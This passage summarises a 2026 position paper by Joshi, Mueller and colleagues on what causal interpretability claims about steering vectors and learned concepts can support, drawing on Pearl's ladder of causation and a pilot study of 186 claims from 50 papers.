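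Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that a causal claim about a feature should specify three things: the quantity it is about, the interventions that would measure that quantity, and the explanations those interventions cannot distinguish. For steering, the quantity is the distribution of outputs after adding the scaled steering vector $\alpha v$. If this distribution changes with $\alpha$, then $v$ can be used to control the behaviour. Saying that the model represents honesty along $v$ makes a further claim, that $v$ corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation. Joshi and colleagues point out that $v$ may instead combine several concepts, may not be unique, or may exploit a shortcut.

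They rank evidence by Judea Pearl's ladder of causation, which runs from correlations, through the effects of interventions, to counterfactuals about a particular case. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half could be read as stronger than the method supported. The study judged a claim's strength by verbs such as "encodes", which may only be the field's usual wording, so the figure is better evidence of how papers phrase their claims than of how often their results are wrong.

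Counterfactuals are easier to test in a neural network than in most other systems, because one can rerun the same prompt with a single edit. Deciding what to hold fixed during the second run is still difficult. Later attention, the values at other tokens and the backup components can all change in response to the edit, and each choice of what to hold fixed defines a different effect.

According to Joshi and colleagues, only some uses require a unique direction. Steering may need just the subspace that contains a concept, while editing one piece of knowledge requires separating it from related knowledge. How the inputs vary determines which concepts can be separated. Joshi and colleagues discuss an autoencoder that learns from pairs of inputs and provably recovers concepts, up to their order and scale, if the pairs vary enough. If sentiment and topic always change together in those pairs,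 the autoencoder cannot recover either one separately. A difference of means has the same limit, however many pairs are used.
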